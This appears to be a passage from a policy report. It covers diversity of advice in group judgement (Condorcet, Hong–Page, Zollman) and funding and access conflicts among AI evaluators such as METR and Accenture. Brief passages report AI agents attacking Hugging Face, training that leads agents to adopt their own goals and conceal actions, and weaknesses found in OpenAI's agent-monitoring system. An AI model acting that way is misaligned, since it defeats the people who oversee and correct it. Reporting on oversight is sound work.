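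Adding a poor forecaster can therefore make the group's forecast worse. If a fourth adviser says 30, the spread rises from 8.67 to 89.19, but the average squared error rises more, from 9.67 to 107.25, so the group's squared error rises from 1 to about 18.

It also matters which way the newcomer errs. An adviser who says 16 is further from the truth than any of the first three, but her estimate improves the average by raising it to 10.75. An adviser who says 8.5 is closer to the truth than any of them but makes the average worse, because his estimate is too low and so was the group's average. In this example, a fourth estimate helps only if it falls between 9 and 17. An official can't check this in advance, but she can ask whether the newcomer relies on different evidence from the others.

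All this depends on averaging, and officials can't average a ban and a licensing scheme. A compromise between two policies may be worse than either, for example if it creates a licence that no agency has the money to enforce. Officials can vote instead, and in 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how the accuracy of a majority vote depends on the accuracy of each voter. If 11 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of picking the better of two policies, the majority will pick it about 75% of the time. That falls to about 25% if each person's chance is 40%.

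According to earlier research summarised in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, but ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. The best-known theorem about diversity seems to contradict the claim about difficult problems.

### Hong and Page's theorem

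Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that a random team can beat a team of the best individuals, because the best tend to think alike. Romaniega has a small example that shows how this could happen. Here it is with the solutions turned into four drafts of a law, which three people try to improve:

| Draft | Quality | Person 1 turns it into | Person 2 turns it into | Person 3 turns it into |
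| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.5 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1 | D | D | D |

Person 1 reaches an average quality of 0.75 across the four starting points, and the others reach about 0.69. But any number of copies of Person 1 will get stuck on draft B if they start from A or B. Persons 1 and 2 together always reach D. Person 3 has the same average as Person 2, but Persons 1 and 3 together do no better than Person 1 alone.

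The theorem extends this to larger groups, under these assumptions:

- Everyone ranks the possible solutions in the same way, and exactly one solution is best.
- Nobody ever makes a solution worse, and nobody can improve on their own result by trying again.
- Each person sometimes fails to find the best solution.
- Whenever a solution falls short of the best, someone in the pool can change it.
- One person has the highest average score.
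- People take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can make a change.
- The pool contains unlimited identical copies of each person.

Hong and Page proved that a randomly drawn group will do better than an equally large group of the best individuals from a larger random pool, provided the groups and the pool are large enough.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem is hardly more than a restatement of its assumptions. She imagines choosing among six problem solvers by throwing a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers, who by assumption always find the best solution together. The best 50 from 10,000 throws will almost certainly be 50 copies of the same solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. Real employers can't hire 50 copies of one applicant, so the theorem doesn't show whom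 they should hire.

She also found that the theorem is false if two solutions can be equally good, because people may then change a solution without improving it.

### The simulation and the replies

Hong and Page's other evidence was a computer simulation, which doesn't need the copies. Solvers move around a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height, and aim to get as high as possible. In one version, each solver has a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, such as (5, 12, 4), which set how many points ahead it checks. It moves whenever one of these steps would take it higher. In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped.

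Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated this on 1,000 rings in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for the nine best individuals, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers were often nearly identical. On one ring, for example, all nine had both 4 and 12 in their lists.

Thompson got a similar result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. When she chose group members to be as different as possible by Hong and Page's measure, the groups did worse than the typical random group. Grim and colleagues reply that this measure is faulty because it counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same numbers. Groups chosen to cover as many different numbers as possible beat the random ones.

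Grim and colleagues cite a reply by Page that repairs the theorem's mistake about ties and one by Daniel Kuehn that defends the theorem's use in political theory. Romaniega isn't persuaded, because he thinks the theorem needs someone who can make progress wherever the others are stuck, which is a kind of ability. He also doubts that people in politics share one standard of what counts as a better solution.

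Thompson and Romaniega are right that the theorem gives officials little guidance. The simulation is more informative because its result wasn't guaranteed, but Grim and colleagues found that the result depends on the problem. On a random ring, the height of one point can't be used to predict the next, so the solver that does best on one ring is just lucky and has no advantage on another. They smoothed the rings by fixing the heights of only some points and drawing straight lines between them. Skill then carried over from one ring to another, and once the fixed points were more than about four steps apart, the best individuals did slightly better than the random group.

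With the fixed points eight apart, the advantage switched back to random groups when solvers could use steps of up to 24 instead of 12. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports another replication and concludes that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability.

If Grim and colleagues' results apply to people, past success is a good reason to choose an adviser when the new question resembles the old ones. For example, someone who has forecast AI test scores well deserves special attention on next year's scores. A range of views is more useful on an unfamiliar question that can be approached in many ways and on which nobody has a track record, such as how courts should assign blame when an AI agent causes damage.

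### Dividing the work

In 1990, the philosopher Philip Kitcher gave a different reason for variety. A scientific community may do better if some members pursue a less promising method, even when everyone agrees which method is more promising.

Say ten teams are looking for a way to detect deception in AI models. Exactly one of two methods can work, and everybody puts the chance that it's method A at 60%. Each team using the right method has a 30% chance of success. If all ten choose A, the chance that someone succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or about 58%. If six choose A and four choose B, it rises to 83%:

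0.6 × (1 − 0.7⁶) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7⁴) = 0.83

Kitcher thought that scientists' desire for credit could produce such a division without anyone planning it. If nine teams are using A, the tenth has about a 6% chance of winning the credit if it joins them (a tenth of 58%) and a 12% chance if it tries B alone. Once seven teams are on A and three on B, no team gains by switching, and the community's chance of success is 81%.

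A funder that gives every grant to the approach it thinks best leaves the community at 58%. It can do better by giving some of the money to its second choice, without doubting its own judgement. This argument is stronger for research than for legislation, because laboratories can try several methods at once, while a country can have only one national law on a subject. Its states or provinces may be able to try others, however.

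### How a community can settle too early

Scientists who all see the same results may stop dividing the work. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives the example of four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both get slightly discouraging results, each 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse than if it is better.

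After all four hear both results, their probabilities that the new treatment is better fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody thinks it is better, so nobody tries it again and no new evidence can correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have continued.

Kevin Zollman's full model, which he took from two economists, repeats these steps:

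1. Each researcher starts with a random belief about whether the new treatment is better.
2. Each uses the treatment she currently prefers on a batch of patients. The old one works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%.
3. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to, and updates her belief by Bayes's rule.
4. The run ends when everyone has gone back to the old treatment or everyone is almost certain that the new one is better.

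With ten researchers and batches of 1,000, a group in which everyone sees all the results finds the better treatment about 89% of the time. If the researchers are arranged in a circle and each sees only her own and her two neighbours' results, they find it about 97% of the time, because a run of bad luck discourages a few people instead of the whole group. Good results also spread more slowly, so the circle takes much longer.

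Zollman thought that this ranking of networks held for any difference between the treatments. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested a wider range of differences and found that the circle has an advantage only when learning is hard. With ten researchers, its advantage was below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups were also less likely to be misled by chance results. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the circle was right every time and the fully connected group 99.1% of the time, but the circle took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group took 20.

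Rosenstock and colleagues add that withholding data is an odd way to deal with having too little of it. A community can instead require a minimum amount of evidence before it drops an idea, or rely on a few stubborn members who keep testing it.

There is also little historical evidence for this. Philosophers often cite research on stomach ulcers, where a large 1954 study failed to find the bacteria that turned out to cause most ulcers. But researchers seem to have given up on bacteria as a cause before that study appeared, so it may not have misled them.

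Laboratory experiments offer more support. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reviews several in which people searched for good solutions to a problem. Limiting what they could see sometimes made the group more successful. Zollman concludes that variety helps with hard problems but has little value for easy ones, and that preserving it can delay agreement and divide a community into hostile camps.

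What people share also matters. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated two groups choosing between rival theories of combustion. One group measured the gas that burning used up, and the other measured changes in weight, which were the better clue. When the groups told each other only what each theory predicted, the gas group continued to prefer the wrong one. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups chose the right one. Analysts who start from different premises may likewise miss what the others know if they exchange only forecasts.

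*Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) reports a related simulation, in which groups did best in the long run when people with similar knowledge stayed close together in the network, because this preserved different knowledge elsewhere in it. By that reasoning, the separation between the AI safety and AI ethics communities may do some good, provided officials hear from both.

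### The claim to be heard

People may also deserve a hearing even if hearing them doesn't make decisions more accurate. John Stuart Mill made both arguments. In *On Liberty* (1859), he defended unpopular opinions because they may be true or partly true, and because even a true belief becomes a dead dogma if nobody challenges it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that people's interests are safe only if they can stand up for them, since even well-meaning rulers overlook those who have no say.

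Later democratic theorists put more weight on equality. If a government uses software to decide who gets disability benefits, it exercises power over the claimants and owes them a chance to object, even if a panel of engineers would have designed the same system without them. A claimant can also say how much a wrongful refusal matters compared with a month's delay. Technical expertise doesn't settle that question, because it is a judgement about what people should have to bear.

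Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, set out four conditions for a proper hearing. She was explaining how a scientific community becomes objective, so her argument is partly about accuracy, but the conditions also suit a public consultation. There must be recognised places for criticism, the community must respond to it, people must share some standards, and nobody's view should count for more merely because that person is powerful. A consultation that collects 10,000 comments and answers none of them fails the second condition.

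Some writers have tried to base democracy on accuracy alone. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, uses Hong and Page's theorem to argue that large and varied groups of citizens make better decisions than a few experts. She also derives her own theorem, "Numbers Trump Ability". Romaniega replies that this theorem, properly applied, would support a form of rule by the knowledgeable. Even if he is wrong, a right to be heard that depends on improving the answer could be lost if a new simulation found no improvement. The claimants' right doesn't depend on such results.

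The democratic argument also has limits. Frontier AI may affect almost everyone, including foreigners and people not yet born, and no committee can hear them all. The argument also gives little reason to fund professional analysts. A policy researcher in Washington is no more affected by AI than most people, so the case for funding her must rest on what she knows or how well she represents people who can't attend.

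### False balance and delay

The main objection to seeking more views is that officials may give weak ones too much weight. Suppose 100 specialists study a question separately, and 90 reach one answer while 10 reach another. A hearing with one witness from each side would make the question look evenly split. For years, some newspapers misled readers about climate change this way by pairing one climate scientist with one person who denied that humans were warming the planet.

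Leaving out the ten would create a different false impression. The committee can hear both arguments and also learn how many specialists hold each view, and why. Witnesses have a right to make their arguments, but the committee doesn't have to believe them. It may conclude that the ten have found a real flaw, or that they haven't and the majority deserves nearly all the weight. The number of specialists on each side matters less if they relied on the same few studies, or if they disagree about values rather than facts.

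A more practical problem is that hearing more views delays decisions. Suppose a bad rule would do $100 million of damage and each month without any rule costs $2 million. If another month of hearings has a 5% chance of making a bad rule harmless, it is worth $5 million on average, more than the delay costs. If the chance is 1%, the month is worth only $1 million and the committee should stop. It should also consider that a persuasive witness might talk it out of a good rule. Nobody knows these numbers exactly, but even rough estimates show that delay is easiest to justify for decisions that are hard to reverse. For other decisions, a government can act now and keep listening.

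Adding people can also make a group's judgement worse. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may not be better for complex problems whose correct answers are hard to demonstrate. This may be compatible with Zollman's view that variety helps with hard problems, because a good solution can be hard to find or hard to recognise. In Hong and Page's simulation, good solutions are hard to find, but everyone recognises a better one at once. In AI policy, people may argue for years about whether a new proposal is an improvement, so extra proposals can prolong the debate more than they improve policy.

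### Choosing the next witness

Studies of real groups have found that diversity sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, according to *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*. The models give some idea of why. For example, a committee considering a rule that companies must report serious accidents might have heard five engineers from AI testing organisations and have time for one more witness.

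A sixth engineer would probably make the same mistakes as the first five, even if he were the best of them. Someone who has run an accident-reporting system in hospitals may know almost nothing about AI, but she knows why staff don't fill in the forms. She is like Person 2 in the example of the four drafts, whose average was unimpressive but who could improve the draft the strongest person was stuck on. The committee can also check much of what she says against hospital records, so it has some chance of recognising a good suggestion.

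An economist who thinks the danger is exaggerated could be equally useful if he has evidence the engineers haven't considered, such as the cost of similar rules in aviation, but he adds nothing if he only repeats a column everyone has read. If the committee has already settled the main question and is arguing about the deadline for reports, hearing from him or anyone else with a new theory of AI isn't worth a month's delay.

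A witness's sex, race or nationality is a weaker guide to what that person will add. But Huang, using a model in *Landscapes and Bandits*, found that demographic diversity helps most in a group whose members otherwise solve problems in the same way, as five engineers may well do. On democratic grounds, people harmed by accidents should have a chance to speak, whatever they add to the committee's knowledge.

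When witnesses speak one after another, some of what they know can also be lost. Zollman's review describes a game in which players guess whether a bag holds more red or blue marbles. Each player privately draws three marbles and then announces a guess. A player who draws two blue and one red after hearing three others say "red" should also say "red". Later players with similar draws should do the same, so the group never learns how many blue marbles its members have seen. The committee could avoid this by asking all six witnesses for written answers, with their reasons, before any of them hears the others.

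## Does funding change what experts say?

Witnesses who answer in writing can't copy one another, but they may still think about who pays them. Funding could affect their answers in four ways, some of which don't require them to say anything they don't believe.

### Four mechanisms

Donors may select people who already agree with them. Suppose a foundation's staff think that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons. They give grants to researchers who think so too, and these researchers publish what they would have published anyway. The grants don't change anyone's opinion, but more people with that opinion now work on the subject full time.

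Recipients may also censor themselves. For example, an analyst might find that a training programme her main donor is proud of has achieved little, and choose to write about something else that year. The donor might have welcomed the finding, but she would rather not take the risk.

Fear of losing access can have the same effect even when a company pays an evaluator nothing, because the company may end that access after one harsh report.

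Friendships and job prospects may soften criticism too. A reviewer who knows a company's engineers will understand why they took a shortcut, and may unknowingly describe it more kindly than a stranger would. She has another reason to be kind if she hopes to work there.

| Mechanism | Do experts say less than they think? | Can it happen without a payment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | No | Yes |
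| Self-censorship towards a donor | Yes | No |
| Fear of losing access | Yes | Yes |
| Friendships and job prospects | Sometimes | Yes |

A company can select its evaluators without paying them, by deciding which ones get access. An evaluator that refuses the company's money therefore avoids only one of the four problems.

### Honest researchers and a biased field

Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner worked out what selection can do on its own in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Their computer model resembles Zollman's, in which researchers compare two treatments and learn from one another's results, but it has some extra features:

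1. Researchers use different methods, and some of these make the worse treatment look better. Everyone reports their results honestly.
2. A company gives money to the researchers whose methods favour its product, so they can run more studies.
3. When a researcher leaves, the newcomer who takes the place tends to copy the methods of productive colleagues.

The community can end up preferring the worse treatment even if nobody alters a result or changes a method to please the company. Holman and Bruner were thinking of heart drugs whose makers funded sympathetic researchers. Those researchers judged the drugs by whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats, and the drugs did this very well. A large trial then found that patients who took either of two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients who took a placebo.

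An invented example shows how fast this could happen. Of 100 laboratories, 20 use a lenient safety test and 80 use a strict one. Company money lets each lenient laboratory publish three times as many papers as each strict one. In each generation, new laboratories replace the old ones and choose a test in proportion to how many of the previous generation's papers used each test.

| Generation | Laboratories using the lenient test | Papers using the lenient test |
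| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 20% | 43% |
| Second | 43% | 69% |
| Third | 69% | 87% |
| Fourth | 87% | 95% |

Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can make this worse. In the example, if a public agency with no stake in the product rewarded laboratories for publishing a lot, it would give 43% of its first grants to the lenient laboratories, which make up a fifth of the total.

The model's assumptions fit AI research. Researchers disagree about methods, company papers get more citations, and students go where they can find supervisors and jobs. A company could, for example, support researchers who count how often an AI system refuses dangerous requests over those who study what users do with its answers. But the model includes only one interested funder, and AI research has several. Companies compete with each other, and the main safety donors prefer researchers who take catastrophic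 risks seriously. The donors' choices may push the field towards alarm while a company's choices push it towards reassurance, and we can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

### Drug trials

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, published the result. A ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in sponsored studies:

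| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.19–1.37 |
| The overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| The conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

Careless methods don't seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of the usual checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. But a sponsor can still favor its own drug by comparing it with a poorly chosen dose of a rival's, or by leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotics directly and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the sponsored trials, so which of two drugs did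 better often depended on which company had sponsored the trial.

Bias may not account for all of the 27%, because companies pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. The last row of the table is harder to explain this way because it concerns how researchers describe results they already have, which is close to the question of what experts say.

These figures apply best to tests of a company's own models. An AI company also has a product to sell, and it can influence what an evaluator looks at. The effect could be larger than in medicine, where researchers usually have to register a trial's main outcome in advance and regulators ask for the data. The figures are a poor guide to foundations that pay for policy research. A foundation's staff may have strong opinions, but the foundation doesn't usually profit from a report's conclusions.

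### Federal and private research money

Sponsored and unsponsored researchers may differ in many ways besides their funding. To address this, Babina, He and colleagues (2020), in *The Color of Money*, used sudden changes in the budgets of narrow federal research programmes. They linked grants at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2016 to patents and tax records, then compared colleagues in the same department and year whose specialities had gained or lost federal money for reasons unrelated to the researchers themselves. Private money mostly replaced the lost federal money.

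Raising the average federal share of a researcher's funding by a tenth cut the chance of a patent in the next year by 56% and raised the chance of becoming a high-tech entrepreneur within three years by 46%. Both events are rare, so these large percentages involve few people. More federal money also made researchers more likely to stay in academia and less likely to join an established company, and more private money had the opposite effects.

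Of the company-funded researchers who later worked for one of about 500 funding companies, 20% joined the company that had funded them, compared with 0.2% if they had chosen at random. A battery specialist wouldn't choose at random anyway, but sponsorship evidently introduces researchers to a future employer. This probably carries over well to AI, where there are far fewer companies and they pay much more than universities do.

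Data on patents and jobs can't show whether company money changes what researchers conclude. Babina and colleagues also read some of the contracts, which gave companies the first claim on findings and some control over the direction of the research. But researchers were about as free to publish as they were with federal money.

Researchers may still be less open in practice. *What, Me Worry?* (2021), a review by Holman, cites studies in which scientists with company funding were twice as likely to refuse requests for data or materials and to delay publication. Holman also explains that experts on research funding disagree so much because they use different methods. Economists and business scholars, who count papers and patents, usually find partnerships with industry beneficial, while philosophers, who look at particular cases, usually find the partnerships harmful. Holman thinks the economists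 overlook whether the findings are true, which a count of papers can't show.

### METR and Anthropic

Evaluators of AI models depend on companies for access even if they refuse the companies' money. The argument about this dependence has centred on METR since September 2026, when Amodei said every frontier company should give outside evaluators such as METR "employee-like access". He compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

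Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't ask its government supervisors to leave. METR is a non-profit with about 35 employees, only some of whom test models, while Anthropic has thousands of employees.

Gyges's most serious objection is about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also accuses Amodei of acting in bad faith, but offers no direct evidence of his intentions. The objection about personal ties is just as strong if Amodei meant what he wrote.

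METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier companies' employees, but it does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", which let it use the companies' models. Gyges thinks these are worth millions of dollars. Tokens that METR uses to test a model are like the car that a manufacturer lends to a reviewer. But METR also uses them for its own research and engineering, where they replace something it would otherwise have to buy.

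Gyges then looks at METR's donors. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient Giving funded, and it recently received $10 million from a programme at the think tank RAND that Coefficient also funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof. METR has many other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. METR's *Updates* page reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If that total includes the $10 million, the RAND money made up about a seventh of it.

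Gyges says Coefficient's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, are investors in Anthropic. They no longer hold their stake personally, but the non-profit that received it will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. If that non-profit is a private foundation, its public tax return must list its investments, which would show who controls the shares and what they are worth.

Even if Gyges is right about every link, it would have been hard for the donors to use the money to threaten METR, because it passed through Coefficient and RAND first, and staff at each organisation could have objected to improper pressure. Selection is more plausible, because several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient, and people at both organisations are likely to have similar ideas about which risks matter.

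### What companies can change in METR's reports

METR publishes the terms on which it worked, which varied a lot during 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's own account of whether its models might act against the company's wishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information. A few days later, METR (2026) summarised its tests of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

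| Publication | What the companies could do | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on four companies | Leave without explanation, or remove non-public information | METR accepted some removals without noting them |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes of wording and method |
| Assessment of research at Anthropic | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
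| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final version |

METR has less formal freedom in this respect than the industry-funded academics whose contracts Babina and colleagues read. In METR's case, readers can't even tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

Anthropic made the November redactions to avoid helping competitors, which is reasonable, and METR kept the right to say whether they had affected its main findings. But the company decides what would help a competitor. An evaluator who may look at everything but publish only what the company clears can warn the company better than it can warn a government. Anthropic's criteria for the evaluators' work are broader. According to Amodei's September essay, evaluators should check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as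 the finished products. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether the approach will create meaningful oversight.

The best direct evidence that access affects what evaluators say comes from METR. In its report on the four companies, METR explains that its work relies on strong relationships with them. This influenced how it designed the exercise and how hard it resisted redactions. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

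METR stands by its conclusions, and any good editor would cut a claim the writer couldn't defend. The worry is that METR would have kept an equally weak claim if it had been flattering. Its disclosure doesn't settle this, but few organisations would have published one.

### Criticism and continued access

METR has criticised Anthropic several times. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

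METR has criticized OpenAI too. In October, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, reported several previously unknown weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. On 16 November, less than four weeks later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the assessors credible partners but says their access falls short of what Altman promised in September.

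So an evaluator can publish unwelcome findings and still get more work from the same company, which counts against the idea that companies exclude anyone who criticises them. But OpenAI had given the researchers access to look for weaknesses, and it benefits from finding a fault it can repair. Advising a company to stop training its best model would be a harder test of its tolerance. The findings about OpenAI are also weak evidence about METR's independence from Anthropic, because OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are better evidence.

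### The Forum's standard for independence

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published a standard called AEF-1. Transluce, one of the evaluators, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. METR (2025) says in a progress report that its staff contributed to the standard.

AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances, and it requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Its checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor.

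Joe Bak-Coleman, lead author of *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, thinks the standard has serious gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he points out that the word "simultaneously" means the standard doesn't cover someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years. Bak-Coleman also says nothing on the checklist would catch an evaluator who had given his shares to his sister.

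He found real cases. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer on the checklist was "No". Bak-Coleman learned this from METR's own list of disclosures, so METR did tell its readers, and the checklist was more at fault than the evaluator. In another case, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its four assessors in November 2026, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds, but wouldn't rule out the arrangement. Medical bodies that write treatment guidelines let panel members with ties to a competitor join the discussion but not vote.

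A page or two of amendments could close these gaps, but no checklist can stop an evaluator from hoping for a job offer or to be invited back next year.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains more broadly that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. His map of these connections shows many opportunities for influence but doesn't measure the influence itself. He would probably accept this, since he argues that public trust matters as well as the evaluators' honesty.

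METR's conflict policy uses a similar test. Staff write down their conflicts in full and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading them. But people at METR have to guess the answer. They could find out by randomly assigning outsiders to read the assessment either alone or with the list of conflicts, then asking how much they trust it.

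### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on how frontier companies should choose evaluators. It had more than 100 initial signatories. The signatories asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and have no "other significant commercial business" with the company they assess.

The same day, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer, with the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

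Accenture therefore appears to fail the Forum's condition about other business. Losing the contract wouldn't ruin it, because $1 billion over five years is tiny compared with its revenue of roughly $70 billion a year. It can also supply far more people than METR, which answers one of Gyges's objections. But even if Anthropic paid it nothing, Accenture would have a conflict of interest, because it earns money by helping other companies adopt AI, and those clients might hesitate if its own evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe.

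Anthropic replies that pooled or government money would be better but that neither exists yet. That is a fair defence of paying someone in 2026, but it does less to justify choosing a firm with so many other reasons to want Anthropic's products to succeed. Stanciuc adds that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or must report, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the payment affects what the evaluators say.

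### The UN's panel on AI

Scientific panels that advise governments face similar questions. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 expert members. On 25 September 2026, the British newspaper *Byline Times* reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after the newspaper's investigation.

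Four days earlier, the UN Scientific Panel on AI had published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The brief criticised the industry for lapses in basic cybersecurity and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

The brief makes it hard to argue that the donors bought the panel's silence. But a donor who has invested in AI companies and also supports work on AI's dangers might welcome such a warning, so its tone doesn't rule out another kind of influence. Critics would need to show that the panel left something out or chose members whose views suited the donors.

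The panel's rules are easier to criticize. Tech Policy Press notes that the panel's preliminary report names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't give amounts. The report also doesn't make clear how the panel manages donors' influence or members' own interests. The governments that created the panel had avoided the subject. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution. Member states set the procedures for the equivalent panels on climate change and biodiversity, including the rules on conflicts of interest.

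Public money doesn't guarantee independence either. Tech Policy Press argues that the most serious problem at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is that governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line.

### Telling selection from pressure

A critic who finds that a company's grantees rarely criticise it hasn't shown that the grants silenced them. To find out, researchers could compare what people wrote before and after they applied for money. In this invented example, the figures are the share of each group's articles that criticise the company:

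| Group | Year before the grants | Year after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts who received a grant | 20% | 12% |
| Applicants who didn't | 60% | 58% |

After the grants, criticism was 46 percentage points lower among the grantees than among the other applicants. The gap was already 40 points before anyone received money, so most of it is due to selection. Criticism then fell by eight points among the grantees and by two among the other applicants, and the six-point difference is the best estimate of the grants' effect.

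Those six points could still mean either that the grantees are holding back or that they got to know the company better and changed their minds. An anonymous survey would help distinguish the two, because grantees who are only holding back should be as critical as ever when nobody can identify them.

The comparison would be more reliable if the funder chose at random among applicants it rated about equally. The two groups would then start out alike, and any later difference would come from the money. Funders may be unwilling to do this, but accidents can serve the same purpose. The collapse of FTX, which had nothing to do with its grantees' work, ended payments from its charitable arm. Researchers could check whether former grantees became more critical of effective altruism and its donors than similar people who had never taken FTX's money. They would have to allow for the scandal, which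 gave everyone something new to criticise.

Testing whether fear of losing access changes what experts say requires a different approach. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of models since 2023, 12 in partnership with the developer and three without company involvement. Comparing the two groups would not show whether fear made METR less critical in the 12, because the other three all covered models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and any difference could equally be due to the models. A better test would have two teams assess the same model from the same evidence, with only one team hoping to work with the developer again.

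Evaluators could also deposit a draft with a third party before the company sees it. After a year or two, someone could compare the drafts with the published reports and count how many criticisms and how many compliments had been removed. The drafts wouldn't include criticisms that the evaluators had decided not to write down. Interviews with former staff who had left the field and no longer needed anyone's permission or a reference would probably be the best source for those.

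## What an outside analyst needs to reach policymakers

An outside analyst avoids some of the pressures that funding puts on other experts, but she still has to pay for her work and find someone in government who will use it.

### From a finding to a rule

In this invented case, several states use a frontier company's chatbot to answer questions from people on welfare. An independent analyst suspects that the chatbot gives the wrong appeal deadlines when people write in Spanish. She wants a federal rule that makes states test such systems in every language their claimants use.

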